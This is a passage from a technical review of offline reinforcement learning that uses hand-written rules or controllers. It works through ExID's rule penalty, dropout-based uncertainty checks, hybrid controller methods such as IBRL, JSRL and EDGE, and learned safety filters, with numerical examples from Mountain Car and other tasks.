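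In Mountain Car, the decision tree could serve as a mask in the Bellman target. The tree selects pushing right in the state just past −0.8, so the target would use only the critic's value for that action. With the first set of estimates above, this gives −1 + 0.99 × (−22) = −22.78, much closer to the correct −20.8 than the ordinary target of −5.95. But the critic's value for pushing right in that state is also a guess, and if it were −5, the target would be −5.95 again.

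## Training the value network towards the rules' actions

ExID, a method from Gangopadhyay and colleagues, tries to improve the critic's estimates, whereas a mask only determines which of them enter the target. While the critic trains, an extra term in the loss pulls the value of its own greedy action and the value of the action the rules recommend towards each other. The finished policy takes the greedy action, so the rules affect its choice only if this term changes which action has the highest value.

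### From a decision tree to a teacher network

ExID first turns the decision tree into a neural network, known as the teacher:

1. Draw states uniformly at random between the lowest and highest value of each state variable.
2. Run each state through the tree and note the action. A state that no rule covers gets a random action.
3. Train a network by behaviour cloning to predict that action from the state.

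In Mountain Car, this training needs neither recordings nor a simulator. The hand-written tree labels about 35% of the samples "push left" and the rest "push right". At this stage the teacher can do nothing that the tree can't, but it is a network so that later training can revise it.

Uniform sampling produces some combinations of numbers that never occur together. In the grid worlds, almost all the samples would be like this, because the 98 numbers describe a picture and random numbers rarely form a sensible one. Gangopadhyay and colleagues therefore collected the grid states by running a fixed policy with random actions. This requires access to the environment, which an offline learner isn't supposed to have.

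### The rule penalty

The critic trains on small batches of recorded transitions. In each batch, ExID picks out the states that match a rule and in which the critic's greedy action differs from the teacher's. It then adds a penalty to the CQL loss:

L = L_CQL + λ · E[ ( Q(s,a_greedy) − Q(s,a_teacher) )² ]

The average covers only the selected states, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0, the method is ordinary CQL.

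Suppose that in one such state the critic assigns a value of 1.0 to the rule's action and 1.8 to its own greedy action. With λ = 0.5, the penalty is 0.5 × 0.8² = 0.32. Its derivative is 2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8 with respect to the greedy action's value and −0.8 with respect to the rule action's value. A gradient step of size 0.1 therefore lowers the greedy action's value by 0.08, to 1.72, and raises the rule action's value by the same amount, to 1.08.

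The difference has shrunk from 0.8 to 0.64, and each further step multiplies it by 0.8. After ten steps the values are about 1.44 and 1.36. The updates get smaller as both values approach 1.4, so the rule's action never gets the higher value. Gangopadhyay and colleagues write that the penalty is zero only when the critic's greedy action is the teacher's, but it is also zero when the two actions have equal values.

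### What breaks the tie

That example leaves out the CQL loss, which decides the matter in recorded states. Suppose every recording of a state shows the same action and the rule recommends a different one. Let g be the recorded action's lead over the rule's action, and p the softmax weight of the rule's action. CQL pushes the rule's action down with a force of αp, and the rule penalty pulls it up with a force of 2λg. The two balance when

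g = αp / 2λ

Gangopadhyay and colleagues set α to 0.1 and, on most tasks, λ to 0.5. Since p is then just under one half, the recorded action leads by about 0.05. The two forces also cancel on the recorded action, whose value settles at its Bellman target. (This treats each value as a separate number in a table. A network with shared parameters won't settle so neatly.)

The critic therefore still rates the expert's action slightly above the rule's, whereas CQL alone would have kept widening the gap. But the gap stays this small however bad the rule's action is. If the expert's action is worth −20 and the rule's −24, the critic ends up valuing them at about −20 and −20.05.

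If the rule and the expert agree, CQL already raises the value of the action they both choose, and the penalty only speeds this up. Whether or not they agree, the recorded action should rank first once training has settled, so with consistent expert data the penalty should change few of the policy's choices in recorded states. It has more influence where the recordings contradict each other, because a small change in the values there can change which action ranks first.

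### A margin would put the rule first

*Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (2017) used a different term to train Atari players on recordings of a human:

J = max over a of [ Q(s,a) + l(a) ] − Q(s,a_expert)

Here l(a) is zero for the expert's action and a fixed positive margin for every other action. The loss is zero only when the estimated value of the expert's action exceeds that of every other action by at least this margin.

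The rule's action can take the expert's place in the loss, with a margin of 0.5. In the worked example, the loss is then 1.8 + 0.5 − 1.0 = 1.3. Its derivatives with respect to the two values stay at 1 and −1 until the loss reaches zero, so the updates don't shrink as the loss falls. With the same weight of 0.5 and step size of 0.1, each value moves by 0.05 per step. The values are equal after eight steps and stop changing after 13, with the rule's action at 1.65 and the other at 1.15.

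Training this way can be slow when there are many actions, because each step lowers the value of only the highest-valued competing action. *Learning from Pixels with Expert Observations* (2023) describes a strict version that averages over every action within the margin, lowering all their values at once.

For a crude rule, though, a margin is dangerous in recorded states. When the rule contradicts the expert, the margin loss pushes up the value of the rule's action with a constant force of 0.5, while the opposing force from CQL can't exceed 0.1. The rule's action would therefore end up with the higher value, even though the Mountain Car rule drives much worse than the expert. The margin was safer for the Atari agents because their favoured actions came from a competent human and they went on to practise, eventually beating the best demonstration in 14 of 42 games. In recorded states, ExID's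 weaker penalty looks like the better choice.

### Revising the teacher

Even a weak pull towards a poor rule does harm if it never stops. In cart-pole, Gangopadhyay and colleagues found that a teacher they never revised made the policy perform worse later in training. ExID therefore uses the critic to correct the teacher. It leaves the teacher unchanged during an initial warm start so that the critic can first learn from the expert's recordings. It then periodically compares the critic's actions with the teacher's in the recorded states where the two disagree, and revises the teacher only if, on average over the batch, the critic's actions have both a higher value and a lower variance.

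A revision trains the teacher to favour the actions that the critic values most, and the rule penalty drops out of that update.

The condition on value tests very little, because the critic's action is by definition the one it gives the highest value, so it scores higher than the teacher's action wherever the two differ. Only random noise can change this, if the critic picks the action on one pass and scores it on others. The decision therefore depends almost entirely on the variance.

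That variance comes from dropout, a technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units on each pass. Normally dropout runs only during training, where it reduces overfitting. Monte Carlo dropout keeps it running afterwards. The same state and action go through the network T times, with a different selection of units switched off each time, which gives the values Q₁ to Q_T. If their mean is Q̄, the variance is

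Var = (1/T) · Σₜ (Qₜ − Q̄)²

ExID makes ten passes through the value network, switching off each unit with a probability of one half. The passes should give similar values if the data are enough to determine the value, and different ones if they aren't. The idea comes from *Uncertainty Weighted Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Zhai and colleagues, 2021), which used the variance across passes to give uncertain state-action pairs less weight in training.

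Suppose four passes give values of −19, −21, −20 and −20 for the critic's action, so the mean is −20 and the variance is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.5. For the teacher's action they give −22, −26, −24 and −24, with a mean of −24 and a variance of 2. The critic's action has the higher mean and the lower variance, so ExID revises the teacher. If the values for the critic's action were −12, −28, −20 and −20 instead, the mean would be the same but the variance would be 32, and ExID would leave the teacher unchanged.

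### How dropout variance can mislead

A value can have low variance even if the data don't support it. Suppose the network's output is the sum of 100 equal contributions, and dropout either removes or doubles each one with equal probability. If the contributions add up to −20, each is −0.2 and the variance is 100 × 0.2² = 4. If they add up to −5, each is −0.05 and the variance is 0.25. If both actions are really worth −20 but the critic overrates one at −5, the overrated action has the higher value and a sixteenth of the variance, so it passes both conditions. Real networks are more complicated because positive and negative contributions can cancel. But in a task where every reward is negative, an overestimate is closer to zero, which could easily make it look more certain.

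Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proved two results that are relevant to the check. First, copying every example in a dataset a thousand times doesn't change the spread that dropout produces, so the spread doesn't measure how much evidence there is. Second, training on a squared error, with the target treated as independent of the estimate, passes none of the target's uncertainty to the estimate. At the edge of the Mountain Car strip, the wrong target of −5.95 depended on a guess about the next state, but the loss would not make the critic less certain of that target than of a correct one.

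Experiments support this. In *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2019) trained agents to cross a small grid from left to right, then started them on the right, where they encountered states not included in training. Dropout variance was higher in the new states at some points in training and lower at others. In a network with ten output heads, each trained on a different random part of the data, the heads' outputs varied more in the new states throughout training.

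Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, fitted simple curves and surfaces to data with a deliberate gap. Two Bayesian methods became less certain inside the gap. Dropout variance stayed roughly constant and was sometimes lower there, even though the errors in the gap were large when fitting a surface. An ensemble of networks trained from different random starting points gave more sensible uncertainty estimates. These were regression tasks with no rewards or actions, and the networks used much less dropout than ExID. Still, anyone building on ExID would do well to replace its dropout test with an ensemble.

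ExID is partly protected from these problems because it runs the check only in recorded states. CQL favours the recorded action there, so most revisions probably copy the expert's choices into the teacher, as intended. Averaging over the batch weakens this protection. For example, if the critic's variance is lower by 5 in one state and higher by 1 in each of three others, the average still favours the critic, and the teacher learns the critic's actions in all four states.

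### The penalty covers only recorded states

ExID uses the teacher's actions only in states from the dataset, although the teacher can supply an action for any state. The penalty and the revision test both draw their states from the dataset, and when the policy runs, it selects actions using only the critic. As with CQL, the loss has no term for unseen states, so the rules can affect the policy there only through the critic's shared parameters.

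Suppose the critic is linear, so that the value of each action is a weighted sum of the state's features, and the recorded state's feature vector has length 1. The update that raised the value of the rule's action by 0.08 in that state also changes the action's value in any other state, by 0.08 times the dot product of the two feature vectors. The value rises by 0.072 if the dot product is 0.9 and falls by 0.024 if it is −0.3. The change depends on how similar the features are, not on what the tree recommends in the second state, so the update can raise the action's value even where the rule's condition does not hold.

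This is a serious problem in Mountain Car, where every state left in the reduced data ends at the leaf that pushes right. Until a revision changes the teacher, the penalty can therefore raise only that action's value, and the advice to push left never enters the loss. ExID still scored well on this task, so the improvement must have some other source. It may come from the dropout in ExID's critic, which also affects generalisation, or from the revised teacher, which may have learned from the expert to push in the direction of travel, an approach that works in most of the valley.

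The grid worlds suit the method better. The states missing from the data have an obstacle on the agent's right. Many recorded states have a clear cell in front, and the avoidance tree recommends moving forward in all of them. That action is still correct when there is an obstacle on the right, so the critic only has to ignore one unfamiliar input value. If the front and the right are both blocked, the critic may carry over "turn right" where the tree recommends "turn left". This mistake does little harm because turning on the spot doesn't cause a collision.

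Gangopadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that ExID depends on the overlap between the rules and the data, and leave removing that dependence to future work.

### Applying the penalty to synthetic states

One way to remove it is to compute the penalty on the synthetic states used to train the teacher. These states already have labels, and the penalty needs only a state and an action, not a reward or next state. The loss would then include a term for every region the rules cover.

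Ties between action values would matter much more in states the data do not cover, because there is no recorded action to break them. A critic that ends with two equal values may pick either action, so the penalty would need a margin. The quality of the rule would then be decisive, because with a strong enough margin and no recorded actions to counter it, the policy would follow the rule throughout those states, including its mistakes, such as the Mountain Car tree's rocking around −0.5.

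The penalty also doesn't ensure that the values are at the right overall level. In the earlier example of the state just past −0.8, the critic's estimates were −5 for doing nothing, −20 for pushing left and −22 for pushing right, while the state is worth −20. The tree recommends pushing right. Without a margin, the penalty moves −5 and −22 towards each other until both reach −13.5. The target for the last recorded transition becomes −1 + 0.99 × (−13.5) = −14.4, which is closer to the correct −20.8 than the original −5.95. This improvement is luck, because if all three estimates had been −5, they would have tied from the start and the penalty would have left them there.

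Uniform sampling also produces impossible states. In Mountain Car, about 6% of the samples lie beyond the flag, where the episode is already over. Others are less obviously impossible. For example, a car at 0.45 moving left at full speed would have been at 0.52 one step earlier, which is also past the flag. A small network that has to fit labels for such states may fit the real ones less well. *Guided Data Augmentation for Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* describes a related problem: most methods for inventing extra training data do so at random and produce highly suboptimal experience. For the rule penalty, somebody who knows the task could filter the samples, or could run the rules in a simulator and keep the states that come up. The filter takes a line or two of arithmetic in Mountain Car, but designing one for patients described by dozens of measurements would require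 research of its own.

### Does the method provably reduce error?

Gangopadhyay and colleagues offer a proof that ExID reduces generalisation error, the return that a policy loses compared with the best policy. The proof assumes that, in recorded states that the rules cover, the teacher's action has a higher true value than the one ordinary offline learning would choose. They split the sum in the performance difference identity into states that the rules cover and all other states, then argue that ExID improves the first part and leaves the second about the same.

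The central inequality in the appendix points the wrong way. The terms in the sum are Q* − V*, the value of the chosen action minus the best available value, so they are never positive. If the ordinary policy's action is worth 3 less than the best one and the teacher's is worth 1 less, the sums are −3 and −1, and the better policy has the larger sum. The printed inequality gives ExID the smaller sum, which would make it the worse policy. Reversing the inequality sign corrects the slip.

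The other gaps are harder to close. The proof applies the condition to every state the rules cover, including unrecorded ones, so it assumes the good behaviour in missing states that the method is meant to achieve. It also assumes that the trained policy acts like the teacher, although the penalty alone can at most produce a tie.

Finally, the proof assumes that the policy keeps visiting the same states, although changing its actions changes which states it reaches. Suppose the ordinary policy's action in state A always leads to a return of −30, while the teacher's action leads to state B, where the best action would bring the total to −20. The condition holds, because −20 is better than −30. But if the rules don't cover B and the policy chooses badly there, ending with −50, following the teacher in A has increased the lost return from 10 to 30. Something similar could happen in Mountain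 Car if a better push on the left slope sent the car into the valley at a speed missing from the critic's training data.

A narrower result does hold if each action is scored by the return from taking it once and then following the ordinary policy, π. If the new policy departs from π only where its action scores at least as high as π's, its return is at least as high as π's from any starting state. This follows from the version of the identity that compares any two policies. The example above doesn't meet this condition, because π would choose badly in B and the teacher's action would therefore score −50.

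The condition has to hold in every state where the policy changes its action, including unseen ones. Checking it in unseen states requires trials or a simulator. The proof does not show that ExID's training would satisfy the condition, so the evidence for the method is experimental.

### Continuous actions and later work

ExID works only with a short list of discrete actions, because it compares their values to find the greedy one. A steering angle or a dose has too many possible values for that, so a separate policy network has to supply the action. Making the critic value two steering angles equally wouldn't move the policy from one to the other. It is more direct to pull the policy network itself towards the advised action, by adding a term such as

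w · ‖π(s) − a_advised‖²

An older method, the Q-filter, sets the weight w to 1 if the critic values the advised action above the policy's and to 0 otherwise. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Based Smooth Policy Regularisation for Reinforcement Learning with Few Demonstrations*, replace this switch with a probability estimated by an ensemble of critics:

w = Φ( (m₁ − m₂) / √(v₁ + v₂) )

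Here m₁ and v₁ are the mean and variance of the critics' values for the advised action, m₂ and v₂ are those for the policy's action, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are −20 and −21 and both variances are 2, the weight is Φ(0.5) = 0.69. If the means are swapped, the weight is 0.31, whereas the Q-filter would give 0. In a block-stacking task, the method succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 6.4% for an existing method after the same amount of practice.

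This weight could replace both of ExID's conditions, and it applies to each state separately instead of relying on batch averages. When the critics' estimates differ widely, as they should in a gap, the weight moves towards one half and the policy moves part of the way towards the advice, which is sensible. But the advice in these experiments came from demonstrations, and the learners trained by interacting with the environment. Nobody has yet shown that the weight works with written rules on fixed data.

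Guiding the policy doesn't necessarily correct the critic. In *Expert Behavior Prior Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a policy with guidance from a second network that proposes highly valued actions. In a toy task with states from 0 to 1,000, the guided learner's values were closer to the truth than an ordinary learner's over most of the range, but both were wrong between 900 and 1,000. The best rewards lay near 800, so the policies had stopped going further and had collected little data there. These learners could explore, whereas an offline learner can't collect new data, so guidance alone is unlikely to correct its values in such a region.

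The work closest to ExID on fixed data still averages over recorded states. *Pseudo-Expert Regularized Offline RL for End-to-End Autonomous Driving in Photorealistic Closed-Loop Environments* (2025) pulls a driving policy towards an action built by interpolating between an expert's trajectories, and then picks the nearest entry in a fixed list of manoeuvres. This advice is available only for states in the dataset. *Expert-Guided Online Reinforcement Learning for Stable and Sample-Efficient Control of Dynamical Systems* (2025) also lets its learner interact with the environment, but notes that performance depends on how well the expert's data cover the states the policy visits.

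*Leveraging Fully-Observable Solutions for Improved Partially-Observable Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wijesundara et al., 2025) addresses when an adviser is worth following, which ExID leaves to trial and error. It adds guidance from an expert that sees the full state to a conservative offline learner that sees only part of it. The expert can mislead the learner, because its best action may depend on information the learner lacks. Wijesundara et al. define a ratio that measures how much the learner gains from the expert, and an estimate of it that can be computed from trained policies. A rule's author often sees more than the learner too. For example, a nurse's rule of thumb may depend on how a patient looks, which the dataset does not record.

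## Letting a rule-based controller act alongside the learned policy

ExID uses its rules only during training, so the trained policy acts without them, even in states where the decision tree gives a sensible action and the critic's estimates are unreliable. Other designs run the rules alongside the policy and let them choose or adjust actions directly. The rules can be a decision tree or a hand-tuned controller.

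### Switching to the rules in unseen states

The simplest design scores how unfamiliar each state is. The rule-based controller acts if the score reaches a threshold, and the learned policy acts otherwise. Gangopadhyay and colleagues compared ExID against switches of this kind.

For the reduced Mountain Car data, a perfect detector would check whether the position is above −0.8. The tree would control the car from every starting position, and the learned policy would take over only if the car climbed into the strip. A car that starts at −0.52 would still rock around −0.5 until time ran out, because switching between controllers doesn't correct the rules' mistakes.

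Real detectors, such as the distance and ensemble checks described earlier, make two kinds of error. A miss leaves the learned policy in charge of an unseen state. A false alarm hands a familiar state to the rules, which usually do worse there. Suppose that 2% of the states are unseen and that each false alarm costs 1 point of return. The average cost per step then depends heavily on the cost of a miss:

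| Setting | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Cost if a miss costs 10 | Cost if a miss costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never switch | 100% | 0% | 0.20 | 20 |
| High threshold | 50% | 1% | 0.11 | 10 |
| Low threshold | 5% | 10% | 0.11 | 1.1 |
| Always use the rules | 0% | 100% | 0.98 | 0.98 |

If missing an unseen state does little harm, the two thresholds are equally good. If it does a lot of harm, even a detector that catches 95% of unseen states does slightly worse than running the rules all the time. In practice, the harm from each error varies, because one miss can lead to more unseen states. A false alarm can also interrupt a manoeuvre, for example if the tree pushes the car right while the policy is still driving it up the left slope.

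Zhang (2026), in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, sets the threshold for switching to the fallback from a tolerated miss rate. The policy runs a simulated electricity network, and the fallback is an optimiser that finds the cheapest action within the network's limits for the current period. Zhang selects held-out states where the policy earns much less, or breaks limits much more, than a good reference policy, and scores each state by how much a set of critics differ in their predictions for the policy's action. With 200 such states and a tolerated miss rate of 5%, the threshold would be roughly the tenth-lowest score, so the fallback would take over in about 190 of them.

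This procedure doesn't limit false alarms. If the critics agree in some of the dangerous states, the threshold has to be low, and the fallback will often act when it isn't needed. The procedure also requires a good reference policy and a way to measure returns from the held-out states, which someone with only a fixed dataset doesn't have.

### Letting the critic choose

*When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (Berthelot, Preux and Akrour, 2026) compares five ways to combine a controller with a learned policy, none of which needs a detector of unseen states. One of them, imitation bootstrapped reinforcement learning (IBRL), uses the critic to estimate the values of the controller's and the policy's actions, then takes the action with the higher value. It makes the same comparison when computing the Bellman target.

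Using the critic to choose between the controller's action and the policy's makes sense only if a separate network proposes the policy's action. A greedy policy already takes the action that the critic values most, so the controller's action could never score higher. In the state just past −0.8, the critic estimated −5 for doing nothing and −22 for pushing right, so it would reject the tree's choice to push right. The comparison is least reliable in states the data do not cover, where the rules could help most.

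Berthelot and colleagues' own method, EDGE, uses several critics and makes the choice random. It first computes a pessimistic value for each of the two actions:

Q_low(s,a) = min Q(s,a) − κ · ( max Q(s,a) − min Q(s,a) )

The minimum and maximum are over the critics, and κ sets how heavily disagreement counts. The controller then acts with probability

p = σ( ( Q_low(s, a_controller) − Q_low(s, a_policy) ) / τ )

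where σ is the sigmoid function and τ sets how gradual the choice is. Suppose two critics give −20 and −22 for the controller's action and −12 and −28 for the policy's. The policy's action has the better average, but with κ = 1 the pessimistic values are −24 and −44. With τ = 10, the controller acts with probability σ(2) = 0.88. Without the penalty for disagreement, the probability would be 0.65.

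*A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) instead uses the critic to help choose between the learned policy and a fallback controller that reliably reaches the goal. Its method, CALF-Wrapper, freezes the trained policy and its critic. It stores a reference value, which starts as the critic's value for the first state. If the current state's value exceeds the reference by at least ν, the learned policy acts and that value becomes the new reference. Otherwise, the choice is random, and the learned policy's chance of acting shrinks at every step.

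The wrapper reaches the goal with at least the fallback's guaranteed probability, even if the critic is badly wrong. The proof requires only an upper limit on the critic's output. If that limit is 0, the critic's first value is −60 and ν is 1, the reference can change at most 60 times. If the random test's success probability starts at 1 and shrinks by 1% per step, the test succeeds about 100 times on average. After the last reference change and the last successful test, the fallback acts alone.

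A critic that outputs −100 for every state in the valley would never set a new reference, so the wrapper would soon leave control to the fallback, which is sensible. But the Mountain Car tree doesn't qualify as a fallback because it gets stuck from some starting positions. The guarantee also covers only where the system ends up in the long run, not whether it reaches the flag within 200 steps or avoids damage on the way.

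### Correcting the controller or taking over from it

Residual learning always uses the controller's action and adds a learned correction to it:

a = clip( a_controller + a_correction, −1, 1 )

Here "clip" cuts the sum off at the ends of the permitted range. Suppose the correction can't exceed 0.3 in either direction. If the controller outputs 0.2, the final action lies between −0.1 and 0.5. Training can then reach the best action if it is 0.4, but not if it is −0.8.

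The two remaining methods are versions of jump-start reinforcement learning (JSRL), in which the controller acts first and the policy then takes over. In the curriculum version, the controller acts for the first part of every episode, and this part shrinks to nothing during training. In the warm-start version, the controller acts for the first part of the training run, and the policy then continues without it.

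### Five methods on four tasks

Berthelot and colleagues built all five methods on the same algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), and gave each the same number of tuning trials. The four simulated tasks came with controllers of varying quality:

- **Four tanks:** two pumps have to hold the water levels in connected tanks.
- **Glass furnace:** a slow heating process has to stay at its target temperatures.
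- **Aircraft:** a plane has to follow a circle at a set altitude, and a crash ends the episode.
- **Runner:** a two-legged robot has to run forward.

The first three controllers were PID controllers, which compute an action from the current error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change. The runner's controller repeated a fixed rhythm regardless of the state. Each method trained for a million steps, with 50 random seeds on the runner and 100 on the other tasks. The scores below are averages over the middle half of the seeds, except the controllers' scores, which are plain averages over 16 to 20 runs.

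| Method | Four tanks | Glass furnace | Aircraft | Runner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller alone | 246 | 4,315 | 4,766 | 291 |
| SAC without a controller | 243.1 | 5,406 | −6,099 | 666.9 |
| IBRL | 239.4 | 5,413 | 9,536 | 813.5 |
| JSRL, curriculum | 239.0 | 5,405 | 9,291 | 817.5 |
| JSRL, warm start | 237.2 | 5,409 | 9,651 | 773.5 |
| Residual | 250.4 | 5,424 | 3,211 | 738.8 |
| EDGE | 242.7 | 5,416 | 9,409 | 751.2 |

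Adding a controller helped a great deal with the aircraft, which SAC alone never learned to fly well. It also helped with the runner, even though the controller itself was poor. It made little difference on the other two tasks. The best improvement over plain SAC was 0.3% on the furnace and 3% on the tanks, although Berthelot and colleagues report that no method gained more than about 1% on either task.

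They also write that no method beat the controller itself on these two tasks, and advise deploying the controller as it is. That advice is wrong for the furnace, where their own figures show that every method, including plain SAC, beat the controller by about 25%. It is reasonable for the tanks. The residual method's lead there, 250.4 against the controller's 246, means little because the controller's score varied so much between runs that its average has a standard error of about 10.

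### Three ways to fail

IBRL always takes the controller's action in states where the critic values it above the policy's. The critic then gets no new data on the policy's action there, yet the policy network keeps learning from the critic's value for that action. Berthelot and colleagues expected this to hurt performance most when the controller is nearly as good as anything the learner could find. On the tanks, with 50 seeds per method, IBRL scored 239.7 and plain SAC 244.0 (one-sided p = 0.031). On the furnace, IBRL scored slightly higher than SAC, so they narrowed the claim to controllers that achieve at least 90% of what learning can.

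This evidence is weak because the difference is under 2% and the researchers identified the failure from the same experiments they then used to test it. Both versions of JSRL, which never compares the two actions' values, also did worse than SAC on the tanks, by at least as much as IBRL did.

A better test changed one part of the method at a time on the aircraft task, in shorter runs of 300,000 steps. Always taking the action with the higher value scored 2,293. Making the choice random raised the score to 6,109, penalising disagreement between critics raised it to 5,468, and doing both raised it to 6,230. Either change alone gave most of the improvement. But IBRL slightly outscored EDGE in the full-length runs, so the untrained critic may slow learning more than it lowers the final score.

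On the aircraft, the residual method scored about 6,000 points less than IBRL, EDGE and warm-start JSRL (p < 0.0001 for each comparison). The PID controller used fixed settings to follow a direction that kept turning, and a limited correction couldn't make up for this structural fault. This doesn't explain why the method also scored below its own controller, which it would have matched with a correction of zero. The controller's average is uncertain by roughly 1,000 points, so part of that shortfall may be chance. On the tanks, the same limit was an advantage, as the method matched the controller from the first evaluation while the others needed hundreds of thousands of steps to do so.

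Warm-start JSRL had the best aircraft score when the controller was well tuned. Berthelot and colleagues then randomly altered the controller's settings before training. At one level of alteration, warm-start JSRL fell to −6,590 and EDGE to −4,745 (p < 0.0001). They attribute warm-start JSRL's fall to the poor data recorded during the warm start, which the policy has to learn from after the controller is gone. Warm-start JSRL also lost most of its score on the runner, where no other method had a comparable drop. EDGE's aircraft score was still poor, since the intact controller scores 4,766 without any learning.

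The researchers also tried two disturbances at run time, a constant offset added to the controller's actions and random noise in the learner's observations. Only the residual method kept a positive score on the aircraft under these disturbances, although it did worst without them.

### Choosing a method

Berthelot and colleagues turned these results into a decision rule based on the controller's quality, whether a failure can end the episode early, and the expected disturbance. They measured quality as the controller's return divided by the return of a learner without a controller.

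| Situation | Recommended | Advised against |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of 90% or more, no early ending | Residual | IBRL |
| Quality of 60% or less, no early ending | IBRL, curriculum JSRL | Residual |
| Episodes can end early | Curriculum JSRL, EDGE | Residual |
| Badly tuned controller during training | Curriculum JSRL, EDGE | Warm-start JSRL |
| Offset or noise at run time | Residual | None |

The first three rows apply when there are no disturbances. No method is clearly best if you expect both a badly tuned controller and noise at run time.

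The rule is a reasonable starting point, but most of its rows are based on a single task. It has no entry for quality between 60% and 90%, the range that includes the furnace task. For episodes that can end early, it leaves out the two methods that scored highest on the aircraft task.

The quality measure also has problems. On the aircraft, plain SAC's return is negative, so the ratio is −78%, which is meaningless. The published figures of 98% for the tanks, 80% for the furnace, 50% for the aircraft and 36% for the runner fit a different calculation, which divides the controller's return by the best score of any method. Nobody knows that score before training. Berthelot and colleagues suggest estimating the denominator with a short pilot run, but an offline learner can't do one.

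### Which failures carry over to fixed data

All of these agents learned by acting in the environment for up to a million steps, so the results apply to learning from fixed data only by analogy.

The limit on corrections should still hold in full when the policy is learned from fixed data, because it follows from arithmetic and doesn't depend on where the data came from. It may be even more useful in states the data do not cover, where the learned correction is a guess, because it caps how far a bad guess can move the action.

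The untrained critic should be a more serious problem. If the recordings come from a single expert or controller, the critic has no data on any other action, and choosing other actions at run time does not add any. EDGE's random choice loses its purpose after training, because a frozen critic cannot learn from the extra variety. EDGE's penalty for disagreement between critics could still help if their estimates do differ in states the data do not cover.

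Bad early data should also hurt an offline learner, which trains only on data recorded beforehand and can't practise to make up for its flaws. Poor actions do less harm if they widen the data's coverage, as in Park and colleagues' noisy recordings.

JSRL's gradual handover has no direct offline equivalent, because the learned policy must practice in the environment between one handover and the next. An offline version could hand over by state instead of by time, with the rule-based controller acting until the system reaches a state the data cover. This is equivalent to the hard switch, so it also needs a detector to determine whether the data cover the current state.

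### Process control from a controller's logs

*HOFLON* (Durkin, Stolte and Mercangöz, 2025) learns from fixed data. In one of its two simulated tasks, the program must start up a chemical reactor that makes a polymer and bring the product to its target concentration without overheating. The data contain 20,000 transitions from 100 start-ups by a simple controller whose settings varied at random.

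HOFLON trains its critic to predict the returns that actually followed each recorded action. Its targets therefore contain no guesses about the next state, although they reflect how the old controller carried on afterwards. A second model, an autoencoder, learns to compress recorded pairs of state and action and reconstruct them. It tends to reconstruct unfamiliar pairs badly. At run time, a numerical search picks the action that maximises

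Q(s,a) − λ₁ · (reconstruction error) − λ₂ · ‖a − a_previous‖²

The last term discourages sudden changes. Each search takes about a quarter of a second, and the reactor needs a decision only every 30 minutes.

Over 100 test start-ups, HOFLON's average reward was 13,044, compared with 10,583 for IQL and 10,135 for the original controller. Its rewards also varied much less than the controller's, with a standard deviation of 139 against 1,561. This is good evidence that a program can improve on a controller by learning from its logs, but Durkin and colleagues tested the program under the same range of conditions that produced the data, so the results don't show how it would perform in unseen states. If the reactor did enter an unfamiliar state, the reconstruction error could be high for every action and give little help in choosing between them. HOFLON has no rule-based controller to take over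 in that case, though one could be added to act whenever even the best action had a large error.

### Safety filters learned from recordings

A safety filter lets the policy act freely until an action would lead to danger, then changes that action as little as possible to avoid the danger. Older safety filters need a lot of prior knowledge. The Simplex architecture, as Malaniya and colleagues describe it, switches to a certified backup controller when a monitor predicts a loss of safety. Recovery RL relies more on data. It trains a separate critic, initially on recorded accidents, to estimate the chance of a future violation, and a recovery policy takes over when the estimate is too high.

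Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *V-OCBF*, learn the filter itself from recordings. A person first writes a function ℓ(s) that is negative in unsafe states, such as the distance to an obstacle's edge. From this the method learns a barrier function B(s), which should be negative wherever a collision is coming. Leaving out a discount factor, the target is

B(s) = min( ℓ(s), B(s′) )

If a vehicle is 0.3 from the obstacle's edge but the next state has a barrier value, B, of −0.1, the current state also gets −0.1. At run time, the filter picks the action closest to the policy's choice among those that keep B from falling too fast. The allowed rate of fall shrinks as B approaches zero. The filter uses a model of the vehicle, learned from the same recordings, to predict how an action will change B.

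In a task with one obstacle, a policy trained by behaviour cloning completed 48.9% of episodes safely. Adding the filter raised this to 98.3% and increased the average reward from 20.5 to 54.9. The best of the other methods was safe in 95.8% of episodes. When the filter used the vehicle's true equations instead of the learned model, 99.5% of episodes were safe.

The experiment was easier than learning from patchy data in two ways. The recordings began at 1,500 positions and headings spread evenly over the state space, and the vehicle then steered at random, so the data had no large gap. The cloned policy was also an easy baseline to beat because it had only this random steering to imitate. Inside a real gap, both the barrier and the vehicle model would be guesses, and Tayal and colleagues acknowledge that their barrier does not provide a formally verified guarantee.

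The human-written part of this method specifies what the program should avoid, whereas the rules in a decision tree give the action to take. Specifying what to avoid suits a vehicle near an obstacle, but it would not help in Mountain Car, where no state is dangerous and the car fails by never reaching the flag.

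## Testing the policy on states withheld from training

A tester who has recordings of a whole task can delete a region of states from the data, train a policy on the rest and run that policy in the deleted region.

### Choosing the region

The withheld region must be one that the rules cover and that the policy has to pass through. *When Data Geometry Meets Deep Function* (2022), which introduces the DOGE method, removes the data from two rectangles on the way to the goal in ant mazes. *Offline Retraining for Online RL* (2023) removes every state within 2.5 units of the goal. *Real World Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realistic Data Source* (2022) runs a similar test on robots, leaving out every recording in which the object started in the centre region.

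Withholding the states around the goal makes failures harder to explain, because it also removes the rewards that a critic uses to learn which recordings ended well. This problem is extreme in the Mountain Car test, where the withheld states include both the flag and every starting position.

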